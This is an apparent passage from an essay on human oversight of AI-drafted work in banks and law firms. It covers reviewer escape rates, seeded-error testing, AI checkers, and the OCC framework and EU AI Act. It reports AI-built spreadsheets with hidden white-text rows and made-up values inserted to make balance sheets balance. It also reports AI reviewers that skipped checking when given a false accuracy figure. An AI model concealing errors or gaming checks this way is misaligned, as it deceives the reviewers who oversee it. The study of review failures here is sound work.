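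A direct test on lawyers would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could write a polished advice note that relies on a false rule, then a second version that keeps the rule but has clumsy wording and a few gaps. They would give each version to different solicitors, along with correct notes to measure how often they object to sound advice. If fewer solicitors caught the false rule in the polished version, polish would be the most likely reason.

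Researchers would also have to decide what to tell the solicitors about who wrote the note. Shaw and Nave's participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how accurate their tool was. Reviewers at work often don't know AI was involved. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which more than half of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own. Telling supervisors that AI wrote the note might make them check it more carefully, or less carefully if they trust AI more than they trust the associate.

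## How much checking a draft gets, and how to measure whether it works

Even a reviewer who isn't fooled by polish has limited time for each draft. If AI speeds up drafting and the firm keeps the same reviewers, they have less time to check each draft. More errors can then get through, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people did.

### The escape rate, with a worked example

The basic formula is:

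escape rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The error rate is the share of drafts that are defective when they reach the reviewer. If 10% are defective and the reviewer catches 70% of those, 3% of all drafts go out with an error.

The figures in this example are invented. A credit officer has 360 minutes a day to review memos. The longer she spends on a defective memo, the more likely she is to find the error, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. Suppose that when she spends t minutes on each memo, she catches a share 1 − e^(−t/15) of the defective ones, which is about half at ten minutes and 86% at thirty. Her colleagues used to write 12 memos a day, of which 20% were defective. With an AI tool they produce 36 a day, of which 8% are defective.

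| | Human drafts | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Memos per day | 12 | 36 |
| Minutes per memo | 30 | 10 |
| Error rate | 20% | 8% |
| Detection rate | 86% | 49% |
| Escape rate | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Defective memos that pass in ten days | about 3 | about 15 |

The AI makes errors less than half as often as her colleagues did, but the escape rate still rises by half. To bring the escape rate back to 2.7%, the AI's error rate would have to fall below about 5.3%. Even then, three times as many bad memos would get through as before, because there are three times as many memos. To keep the number that get through at about three in ten days, the error rate would have to fall to about 1.8%.

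The bank could also change the workload. If the AI wrote only 12 memos a day, the officer would have half an hour for each and the escape rate would be 1.1%, far lower than before the bank had AI. If the bank wants all 36, then to hold the rate at 2.7% she needs about 16 minutes for each, which is nearly ten hours of reviewing a day.

The curve is only a guess at how detection depends on time. It assumes that AI memos are no harder to check than human ones, and that the officer will find any error given enough time, but she can't find errors she lacks the knowledge to recognise. It also ignores the low-prevalence effect, which would make her worse at spotting errors as they became rarer. Different assumptions would move the break-even point, and a bank can't work out its own without measuring detection.

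### How long a draft deserves

The officer's hours are fixed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same kind of curve, which comes from 1940s naval search theory, to work out how long reviewers should spend on a draft when they are free to choose. Suppose a reviewer needs an average of five minutes to find an error if there is one and ten minutes to fix it, while an error that goes out takes up ten hours of the firm's time. Catching it first saves 590 minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

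If 20% of drafts are defective, the reviewer spends about 16 minutes on each, and 0.85% still go out with an error. If 8% are defective, the reviewer reaches the same 0.85% in about 11 minutes. So for a reviewer who knows the error rate and has enough time, a better AI tool speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error. That share falls only when the tool's own error rate drops below 0.85%, and by then checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time.

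The invented credit officer is slower, needing 15 minutes on average to find an error. With the same costs, her recommended checking time under the model is about 31 minutes for each human memo and 17 for each AI memo. At those rates, her old workload would have taken just over six hours, almost exactly what she had, but the new one would take more than ten. The recommended time per memo falls after the change, as the bank might expect, but it is still much more than she can now give.

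Lijo also calculates how much a firm loses when reviewers misjudge how often drafts are wrong. A reviewer who believes drafts are wrong a tenth as often as they really are saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but lets through ten times as many errors, which leaves the firm about 33 minutes worse off per draft overall. A reviewer who believes drafts are wrong ten times as often as they are wastes only about seven minutes per draft. These amounts depend on the assumed losses, but under this model overestimating the error rate always wastes less than underestimating it by the same factor.

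### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, all separate sessions of Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not evidence about how people review.

Each reviewer received a brief with nine figures: the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for one quarter. It could check them against the companies' official filings one line at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Some briefs contained a planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or from another company. Under Lijo's instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost, and each error that reached the client counted as ten hours lost. Checking all nine lines therefore saves time only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

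In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewers the true rate, they made lookups in all 40 reviews and no error got through. When Lijo told them that only 3% of drafts were wrong, they made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error, so they caught only about a quarter of the wrong briefs.

Skipping the full check was reasonable given the 3% error rate, but that rate was false. At 3%, a full check would take 27 minutes and save an expected 18, based on the figures in the instructions. The reviewers were also no more likely to accept an error once they saw it. In this part of the experiment, they corrected the error all 20 times they opened a line that exposed one.

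In a further 40 reviews, Lijo told the model to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, but the warning did little good. In 26 of them, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Across all 40, 17.5% of briefs still went out wrong. A firm that uses one AI system to check another should therefore be careful about what it tells the checker, since a supplier's optimistic accuracy figure could stop most of the checking.

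People seldom have a price list for each lookup and, unlike the model, they get tired. The closest evidence on human behaviour that Lijo discusses is an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using on this task only if the client could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. But these consultants were producing the work, so the experiment doesn't show what a second reader would have caught.

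### Drafting takes an hour, checking takes longer

In finance, AI has cut the time to produce a draft far more than the time to check one. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026), AI systems and human experts built financial models, the large linked spreadsheets that banks use to value a company or decide how much to lend it. One task was to assess a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. Finance professionals graded the results on ten tasks.

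| | Average time | Average score | Quicker to rebuild than to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 18.3 hours | 77.2% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 hours | 70.9% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 hours | 61.8% | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both AI models with stronger ones, so the scores are out of date. Ten tasks are also too few to draw strong conclusions from a six-point gap, and GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of them.

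The grading time may be the more lasting result, because a more accurate AI model would not by itself shorten the list of things to check. Grading took an expert over two and a half hours per task. At that pace, one grader could keep up with about seven people building models from scratch, but a single copy of GPT-5.4 running continuously would need between two and three graders. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the graders followed a scoring guide with up to 140 criteria, which is more than most reviewers would do.

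Some of the errors were also well hidden. One system built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a calculation that the spreadsheet program can do with a built-in function. Others inserted made-up values to make the balance sheet balance. Accountants treat a balance sheet that balances as a quick sign that a model is internally consistent, so a reviewer who relied on that check would have passed the spreadsheets with made-up values.

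Banks rarely publish figures on how much review their documents get, but software companies have a record of every review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

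We would expect this if each reviewer can read only so much carefully and approves the rest on trust. But a reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and the share of changes that engineers later had to reverse did not rise. The researchers take that as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that many defects don't lead to a reversal. Programmers also have automated tests, which catch errors that reviewers overlook, and there is no equivalent for a credit memo.

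Reviews may be getting thinner for reasons that have little to do with who wrote the draft. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers public code from more than 200 organisations that develop AI, reports that reviewers wrote fewer comments per line over time on both AI-written and other changes. Humans were about eight percentage points less likely to review AI-written changes, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the changes by contributor. Workload is a simpler explanation for this pattern than reviewers being especially lenient with AI text.

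### Why approval rates and time logs are not enough

A bank usually knows what share of drafts its reviewers approve. Suppose that share is 92%, and that reviewers never reject a sound draft. If 10% of drafts are defective, the reviewers catch 80% of the defective ones, and 2% of all drafts go out with errors. If 20% are defective, the reviewers catch only 40% of them, and 12% of all drafts go out with errors. The bank can't tell from the approval rate which situation it is in, because the defective drafts its reviewers missed are counted as approved.

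At the software company, human comments became much rarer, while the share of changes that engineers merged into the product fell only from 91% to 85%. Someone who tracked only the merge rate would have seen little sign of the drop in comments.

Time logs are a bit more useful, because they can rule out a proper review. A reviewer who approves a thirty-page memo forty seconds after opening it has not read it. But a log of ten minutes may mean that the reviewer read the memo or that they took a phone call with it open. Reviewers who do put in the effort can also check the wrong things. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers with three lookups each caught 48% of the planted errors, so the same amount of checking did not always find the error.

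To measure detection, a firm has to find out what its reviewers missed. It can have an expert re-examine a random sample of approved drafts, which reveals the errors that actually occur. This takes a large sample when errors are rare. If the expert finds nothing wrong in 100 approved drafts, the firm can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all approved drafts contain errors. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean drafts, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of drafts checked. The same arithmetic applies to a firm that wants to stop reviewing an AI tool's work. At Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, the firm would first need 352 fully checked, error-free drafts. The expert can also miss errors, in which case the true rate is higher than the estimate.

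### Reading a seeded-error test

Planting known errors takes less work, because every seeded draft provides information about detection. Suppose a bank puts one error into each of 30 memos and its reviewers catch 24, a detection rate of 80%. With so few memos, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 61% to 92% by the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard calculation for small samples. If the AI's error rate is 8%, the escape rate is probably about 1.6%, but could be anywhere from 0.6% to 3.1%. Even if the reviewers had caught all 30 errors, the true detection rate could be as low as 88%.

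A bank that wants to know whether review has got worse needs bigger tests. If its reviewers caught 24 of 30 seeded memos before the AI tool arrived and 18 of 30 afterwards, chance could easily explain the drop from 80% to 60%. The bank would need roughly 80 seeded memos in each round to be likely to confirm a drop of that size. A small team could reach that number by adding a few each week over several months, provided little else about the work changed in the meantime.

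A reviewer who objects to every memo will catch all the planted errors, so the test also needs clean memos. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes such a test for AI reviewers of scientific papers, and a bank could copy its design. Each paper goes out in one clean version and three versions with a few errors each, graded as subtle, clear or blatant. Planting only blatant errors would make reviewers look better than they are, and putting ten errors in a single memo would soon put everyone on alert.

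The bank also has to choose which kinds of error to plant. When the AI reviewers in Lijo's experiment checked anything, they caught 89% of the figures copied from another company but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. Omissions are especially easy to leave out of a test because, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes about AI in legal work, nothing in a draft points to them. To include one, the bank could take a sound memo on the haulage company and delete the sentence about its largest customer leaving.

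In a seeded test, a planted error that the reviewer misses could end up in a real loan decision or court filing, so someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the seeded drafts and stop them from going any further. Using copies of old files is safer, if the reviewers can't recognise them. Reviewers also need to know that the firm runs such tests. Coney, the consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests sharing anonymised results with the whole team, which should make people less inclined to treat the tests as a trap. He also suggests that reviewers record how confident they are before and after verifying a draft. High confidence with a low detection rate would show that reviewers are unaware of the errors they miss.

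### Judging first and looking up sources

Seeded tests would let a firm compare remedies on its own reviewers. A firm would be wise to do this, because hardly any of the published evidence on remedies comes from banks or law firms.

The best-tested remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, summarises research showing that in one-off decisions, this kind of step reduced automation bias more reliably than explaining the AI's reasoning did. But three versions of it failed in an experiment where 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the ones a firm most needs to influence.

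A full independent judgement is also slow. The hypothetical credit officer has ten minutes per memo, too little to form her own view of a haulage company. She could spend two minutes listing what a sound memo on a haulier must cover, such as its largest customers and its other debts, and then check the draft for those points. This shorter version is untested, but it is one of the few quick ways to catch an omission. It would stop working if reviewers began pasting in the same list every time.

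Compulsory source lookups would have stopped the invented rule in Cork v Smith and most of the false citations in the American filings. They work best when the lookup is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. So a drafter should attach the relevant page with the passage marked, because a bare reference leaves the reviewer to find both. If this halved the time the credit officer needed to find an error, the escape rate for her 36 memos would fall from 4.1% to 2.1%, with no change in her hours or the AI's accuracy.

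Part of the work falls on the drafter, who has to find the page. That helps even before the officer checks anything, because a drafter can't attach a rule that doesn't exist. But at a minute each, forty references in a memo would take the officer forty minutes, so she would have to pick the ones the conclusion depends on. Lookups also don't catch omissions, and reviewers can end up clicking links without reading the pages, as the Australian department's list of broken links suggests.

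### Disclosure and rotation

Telling the reviewer that AI wrote the draft takes almost no effort, but there is no good experiment on whether professionals catch more errors in a draft labeled this way, and any effect will probably fade once every draft has the label. Giving Lijo's AI reviewers an error rate changed their reviews, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, while a general warning barely affected them. This suggests that a label might be more useful to human reviewers if it gave measured facts, such as how many errors the firm found in its last hundred drafts of that type and where they were. A label with out-of-date figures could be worse than no label.

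Rotation has even less evidence behind it. Coney recommends moving reviews between teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for errors, and occasionally bringing in outside experts, who haven't had time to become complacent. These ideas are plausible, but nobody appears to have tested them on AI-drafted work. A new reviewer also knows less about the borrower and the drafts' usual weak points, and Berg's risk managers may have done well partly because they always dealt with the same loan officers. If every team reviews nearly faultless AI memos, giving reviewers a period of different work might help more than having them review another team's memos.

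Seeded errors can also train reviewers, as they did in the visual search experiments by Becker and colleagues. Staff must spend time writing convincing errors and reviewing drafts that nobody will use. If the bank reuses the same few kinds of error, reviewers' test scores will improve while real errors keep getting through.

### Checking the riskiest drafts

Human oversight can be the largest running cost of an AI system. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable costs of one AI agent for banking customer service. The article argues for putting people where an error would do the most damage or be hardest to reverse.

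Selective checking helps the credit officer only if she checks the right drafts. Suppose she uses a risk score to choose 12 of her 36 memos, spends half an hour on each, and approves the rest unread. If those 12 contain three quarters of the defective memos, the escape rate falls from 4.1% under equal treatment to 2.8%. If the score is useless and the 12 contain only a third of the defective memos, the rate rises to 5.7%. The bank therefore has to test the score.

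Meta, the owner of Facebook, does something similar with software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had released more than 331,000 code changes after automated checks, many without any human review. The system excludes code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and serious incidents were a fiftieth as common. But the system had selected the changes because they looked safe, so they should have caused fewer problems anyway. The comparison doesn't show what human reviewers would have caught in them.

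In Meta's example of how its risk score works, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes might catch 60% of those that cause incidents, which leaves the other 40% among the changes that look safe. A bank that copied the approach would also need to send a random sample of its low-risk drafts to a person, or it would never find out if its score was missing a whole class of errors. Low-risk work can also become expensive in volume, since a thousand small mistakes in customer letters may cost more than one bad loan.

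### A second AI as checker

An AI checker doesn't get bored and can read every draft, but many of its flags may be wrong. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinED-Bench, a test with 4,123 planted errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. The best system in the main test, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found 67% of the errors, but only 38% of its flags were correct. For a typical document, that means about three correct flags and five incorrect ones. A flag counted as correct only if it also named the right type of error, but a human reviewer could still benefit from one with the wrong label.

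GPT-4o did worst on errors that required reasoning, such as a growth figure in the text that contradicts a table further down. All the systems did much worse on long documents. Two finance students, a weak stand-in for professionals, checked a sample of the documents. They raised far fewer false alarms but missed between 39% and 56% of the errors, depending on the type. On a small English set, the newer GPT-5 found half of the errors, and 57% of its flags were right, though stronger systems have appeared since.

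More recent results are better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93, so a firm might gain a lot by using several different systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would presumably increase as a firm added systems.

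An AI checker may also overrate AI drafts. Krumdick and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the financial models in their study, and it consistently scored the AI-built ones higher than the human experts did, even with a detailed scoring guide. Without the guide, its scores correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.20, compared with 0.62 with the guide).

The effect on the human reviewer is less clear. Fahn and Li, two academics writing about AI in organisations, argue that people scrutinise work less once they believe a system has already checked it, but don't name the studies behind this. At the software company, automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of changes while human review fell, but the growing workload could explain much of that fall. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers found AI review helped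 with quality and speed, but those who used it did not have less trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews.

For the credit officer, a checker that found half of the errors would still be worth having. If the drafter corrected those errors first and she still spent ten minutes on each memo, the escape rate would fall from 4.1% to 2.1%. If she had to sort through the flags herself and false alarms took up half her time, it would be about 2.9%. Even if she relied entirely on the checker and read nothing, it would be 4%, about the same as with her hurried review now. The first two figures assume that the errors the checker misses are no harder for her to find than the rest. That is optimistic, since both would tend to miss omissions. She could lower the risk of reading less carefully because of the checker by recording her own findings before seeing the AI's, though she may not have time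 for both in ten minutes.

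## What bank supervisors and the law count as real oversight

A bank could use seeded-error tests to find out how many mistakes its reviewers catch, but the main American guidance doesn't require it to. The OCC, which supervises national banks, published that guidance on 4 November 2026 as a framework describing meaningful human oversight of AI, and none of it is compulsory. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its oversight rules won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Both describe what a reviewer should be able to do much more clearly than how well the reviewer should do it.

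### A guide for examiners

The OCC announced the framework in a 2026 bulletin, *Super Intelligence*, named after the US government's new official term for AI. The term covers everything American law used to call artificial intelligence, so it doesn't imply that a bank's software is smarter than its staff.

The OCC's framework is for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and that it contains no enforceable standards. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm commentary, points out that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Some summaries drop this optional wording. One National Law Review article tells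 banks that a reviewer "must have" the necessary expertise, information, authority and capacity. Another, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, says "may need", which fits the framework's status better.

An examiner who finds that loan officers click through AI memos without reading them has limited options. The usual formal criticism is a "matter requiring attention", which the bank has to fix. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), new standards for these took effect two days before the framework came out. To issue one, an examiner now needs to find an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. Neither a departure from the framework nor a possible future violation is enough. The examiner can still raise the concern less formally.

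Banks still have reasons to take the framework seriously. Existing law applies to AI-assisted work, so a bank that fails to report a launderer because an analyst accepted a bad AI rationale may have breached the Bank Secrecy Act. Crowell & Moring also warn that a bank that bases a risk rating on human oversight may have to provide evidence of that oversight. They suggest records of approvals and interventions, but these are weak evidence that anyone examined the draft.

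The OCC used AI to help write the framework, and OCC (2026) states in a footnote that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". The review may well have been thorough, but the footnote doesn't show whether the person looked up the legal citations or just read the text for sense. An examiner who got the same sentence from a bank would have good reason to ask what the reviewer checked.

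### What the April guidance left out

Until November, the federal bank supervisors had no guidance of this kind for AI that writes. They did have guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or breaks the law because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. According to the background section of OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (2026), the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued this guidance jointly in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017, and a further statement in 2021 covered models that support money-laundering checks.

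The agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version doesn't cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own). The agencies' stated reason was that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion piece.

In the system for detecting money mules, a language model puts the reasons for a risk score into words. If a bank used this system, the April guidance would apply to the score but not to the text. Federal supervisors had no guidance for the text, although the analyst reads it first and it looks like a finished explanation.

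When a bank validates a credit-scoring model, it can enter the same application twice and expect the same score. A language model, however, may write two different memos from the same file, and its supplier may change it without the bank noticing. The National Law Review reports that the OCC now recognises that conventional validation may not be enough for such systems.

Generative AI is still subject to supervision, although the April guidance doesn't cover it. Quartz (2026) reported in June that examiners were already asking about AI in routine inspections, and that the three agencies planned to ask the public for information on how banks use it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on their existing risk frameworks, and that supervisors should assess whether their own guidance was "fit for the future". The November framework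 gives the OCC's examiners some of the missing guidance. Mayer Brown calls the OCC the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically on AI, though state supervisors had released their own in September.

### What a reviewer needs

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, as the credit officer does when she countersigns a memo. With a "human on the loop", the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors that may affect the choice between them, including how serious an error would be, whether the bank could reverse it, how independently the system acts and how many cases it handles.

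A reviewer in either role may need the expertise and information to judge an action, the authority to reject, change or halt it, and enough capacity to do both, according to the National Law Review. The OCC also recognises that oversight may be less effective when reviewers approve a high volume of cases or have too little time to intervene in what they monitor. It uses the phrase "a nominal click" for review that has stopped working, as quoted by Crowell & Moring.

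Several of the failures in earlier cases can be explained by the lack of one of these conditions. Compliance staff at Bank of America had plenty of information about their car-auction customer but lacked the authority to close its accounts. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject any recommendation but had only the applicant details the AI had already used. The invented credit officer with 36 memos a day meets every condition except capacity.

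This explanation fits Poulton and Cottee less well. They were qualified, they could have refused to send the letter, and they could have checked the rule on a free website. The judge recorded no caseload that would have prevented them from checking. They apparently met the OCC's conditions but still approved an invented rule, so a bank can't assume that reviewers who have the skill, authority, information and time to check a draft will do so.

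The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes meaningful oversight as requiring "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", as quoted in Shankar's response to one of its consultations. The added condition, incentive, might help. Berg's risk managers had an incentive because they took the blame when too many loans defaulted, and Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they got rewards and feedback. But Poulton and Cottee also had a strong incentive because of their professional liability. An incentive probably works better when the reviewer soon hears about mistakes.

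### Three tools in four tiers

The OCC suggests sorting uses of AI into four tiers. The table follows Crowell & Moring's summary.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly by itself, with a large impact that is hard to reverse | Payment agents, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or carries a lot of weight in a decision, with a human on the loop | AI-assisted underwriting, disposition of money-laundering alerts |
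| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a human must approve, with reversible results and limited sensitive data | Summaries of documents for credit memos, research help |
| 4: Low | No access to customer or financial data, takes no action, fully under human control | Internal productivity tools, general questions from employees |

The tiers are illustrative, and the National Law Review notes that the OCC does not require a scoring formula or assign fixed controls to each tier. A system's technical sophistication matters less than what happens if it fails. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

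AI-assisted underwriting, where AI helps judge whether to lend and on what terms, is in Tier 2. One factor in the rating is whether the bank can trace an output to its reasons. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) links this to adverse action notices, the letters American lenders send to explain why they refused someone credit. A language model can write a convincing reason for any refusal, even if that reason played no part in the decision. The reviewer therefore has to check both that the decision was sensible and that the stated reason matches the figures behind it.

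If loan officers accept every recommendation within seconds, AI-assisted underwriting is hard to tell apart from real-time credit decisions, which are in Tier 1. The software may be identical, and the only difference is how the officers behave, so a bank can't know which tier it is in without measuring that behaviour.

Alert disposition, the decision to close or escalate a money-laundering alert, is also in Tier 2. It typically has a human on the loop, so the AI might close alerts by itself while an analyst monitors. If it closes 2,000 alerts in an eight-hour shift, one analyst has about 14 seconds for each, which is too little time for a practical ability to intervene. The analyst could make better use of the same eight hours by holding back a random sample of the closures and examining those properly, although most wrong closures would still get through on the day.

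Many banks may prefer to have the AI draft a closure rationale that an analyst accepts or rejects. Crowell & Moring advise banks to ask whether the AI merely assists the employee or effectively determines the outcome, and whether the review offers a real chance to prevent an error. An analyst who accepts 500 drafted closures a day would fail that test about as badly as one who watches 2,000 automatic ones, even though approving each closure looks like more human control.

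The tier of an internal drafting tool depends on what it drafts. A tool that rewrites a staff newsletter belongs in Tier 4. A tool that summarises the haulage company's accounts for a credit memo handles customer data and supports a decision, so it fits Tier 3.

### Low-tier drafts that decide a loan

The OCC's distinction between summarising documents and assisting with underwriting makes sense if the credit officer treats the summary as one source among several, but she may not. If the summary leaves out the haulier's largest customer and she reads nothing else about the company's sales, the omission could decide the loan. A tool the bank rated as moderate risk would then have heavily influenced the decision.

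Tier 4 has a similar weakness, because access to customer data is a poor guide to how much an answer matters. Suppose a loan officer asks a general chatbot what multiple of a haulage company's annual profit the bank may lend it. The question contains no customer data. The chatbot invents a clause that allows five times profit, the officer copies it into the memo, and the bank lends £20 million on that basis. The OCC gives general questions from employees as an example of low risk. Lawyer A's first question to the AI tool was also general, since it was about the law and not a client's affairs.

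A drafting tool gets a lower risk tier partly because a person must approve its output. The lower tier then gives the bank less reason to test whether that person catches errors. If the review is weak, the bank has rated the tool too low and may not find out.

Examiners can use the framework to correct this. A tool's rating is supposed to depend on the consequences of its use, and Crowell & Moring warns that productivity tools may deserve a higher rating because of their role in decisions. A bank may also record what each tool is for and reassess it after a material change. An examiner may then treat using a tool outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even when the output looks reasonable. So if the bank approved a chatbot for general questions and officers quote it in credit memos, the examiner can object before a loan goes wrong.

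But somebody has to notice that the text has moved, and copying a paragraph from a chat window into a memo may leave no trace in the system's log. Putting every draft in Tier 2 would avoid the problem, but reviewers would have to spend time on newsletters when they need it for loans. A less time-consuming rule would apply the tier of the decision to any AI text that reaches the decision file. The loan officer's question could stay in Tier 4, but once the clause was in the memo, the officer would have to attach the page of the lending policy it came from.

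### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine, which the article calls automation bias. The Act separately requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which makes criteria similar to the OCC's a legal requirement in the EU.

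The Act covers less of a bank's work, however. AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals counts as high-risk, so the rules will apply to a couple's mortgage application but not to the £20 million loan to the haulage company. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include the money-laundering alerts that the OCC puts in Tier 2. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a high-risk decision, unless they profile people. A tool that tidies up an applicant's documents might be exempt, which raises the same difficulty as the OCC's Tier 3, because preparatory text can settle a decision if nobody checks the material it was based on.

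Article 14 also requires a four-eyes check when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article sets no such requirement for banks, leaving lenders to decide for themselves whether to have a second person check.

Knowing about automation bias probably does little to reduce it. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study had a warning about the generic AI but still gave its advice as much weight as the fair AI's. A developer could meet this part of the Act by putting a clear warning in the manual, and the bank's reviewers could read it, agree with it and keep approving wrong drafts.

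The Act requires developers to state in the instructions for use how accurate their high-risk systems are, but it has no matching requirement to state how many of the remaining errors the overseers catch. On its own, an overly optimistic accuracy figure could even make review worse, as one did for Lijo's AI reviewers.

### Presence or performance

Shankar objects to rules that describe good practice without setting a threshold. Under the Financial Stability Board's approach, an institution's risk assessment includes a rating of how heavily it relies on AI, but the institution need not show that the reliance is justified. The Board contrasts meaningful oversight with the "tick-the-box" kind, and Shankar replies that a menu of practices can't prevent box-ticking. The same objection applies to the OCC's framework, which is even less demanding because banks don't have to follow it.

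The cases largely support Shankar. Pinsent Masons required a qualified person to check AI-assisted work, and two did. U.S. Bank had a colleague's signature on the sham validation of its monitoring software. Both organisations could have shown an inspector a record of human approval.

Legal scholars have reached a similar view. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) describes human oversight as an important but unreliable safeguard, and argues that its quality depends on relationships between people as well as between a person and a machine. Her argument fits the mortgage lender Berg studied, where risk managers could telephone the loan officer with an awkward question. A bank supervisor who looked only at the approval screen would have missed much of what made that review effective.

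The usual objection to a threshold is that no single test would suit every use. If the OCC required reviewers to catch 90% of errors, the rule would be too strict for internal meeting notes and far too lax for a payment agent. A bank could also pass by planting only obvious errors in the drafts it uses to test reviewers. A community bank that makes a few dozen business loans a year could hardly prove whether it met the standard, because such a small test has a wide margin of error.

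This is a good argument against a common pass mark but a much weaker one against measuring detection rates. Without a common pass mark, a bank could still estimate its own detection rate for its Tier 1 and Tier 2 uses by whatever method suited its volume, show the examiner which errors it had planted, and explain what rate it would consider too low. The community bank could have an outsider recheck all of its few dozen loans.

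One of the six main headings in the OCC's framework is assurance, which means evidence that controls continue to work, and human review is one of those controls. Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm, and reviewers are most likely to miss rare errors. An examiner could therefore already ask a bank how it knows that its reviewers catch mistakes. Under the framework, the bank could answer that it doesn't know, and the examiner could then insist on anything better only by finding a legal violation or a material financial risk.

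### Job cuts and the hours left for review

Banks hope to save money with AI partly by employing fewer people in the back office, which handles the processing and checking that customers don't see. The OCC expects AI to lower costs and take over manual operations so that skilled staff can concentrate on more valuable tasks. Review is one of those tasks, but it also costs money, and a bank that cuts the staff who review drafts loses the capacity that the OCC considers necessary for oversight.

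A bank can cut review staff up to a point without making reviews worse. Suppose 40 analysts each spend six hours a day on alerts and together handle 1,440 a day, which gives them ten minutes per alert. If AI summaries reduced the time for an equally careful review to six minutes, the bank would need only 24 analysts. If it cut the team to 12, they would have three minutes per alert, half of what a careful review takes, but the bank's records would still show a human decision on every alert.

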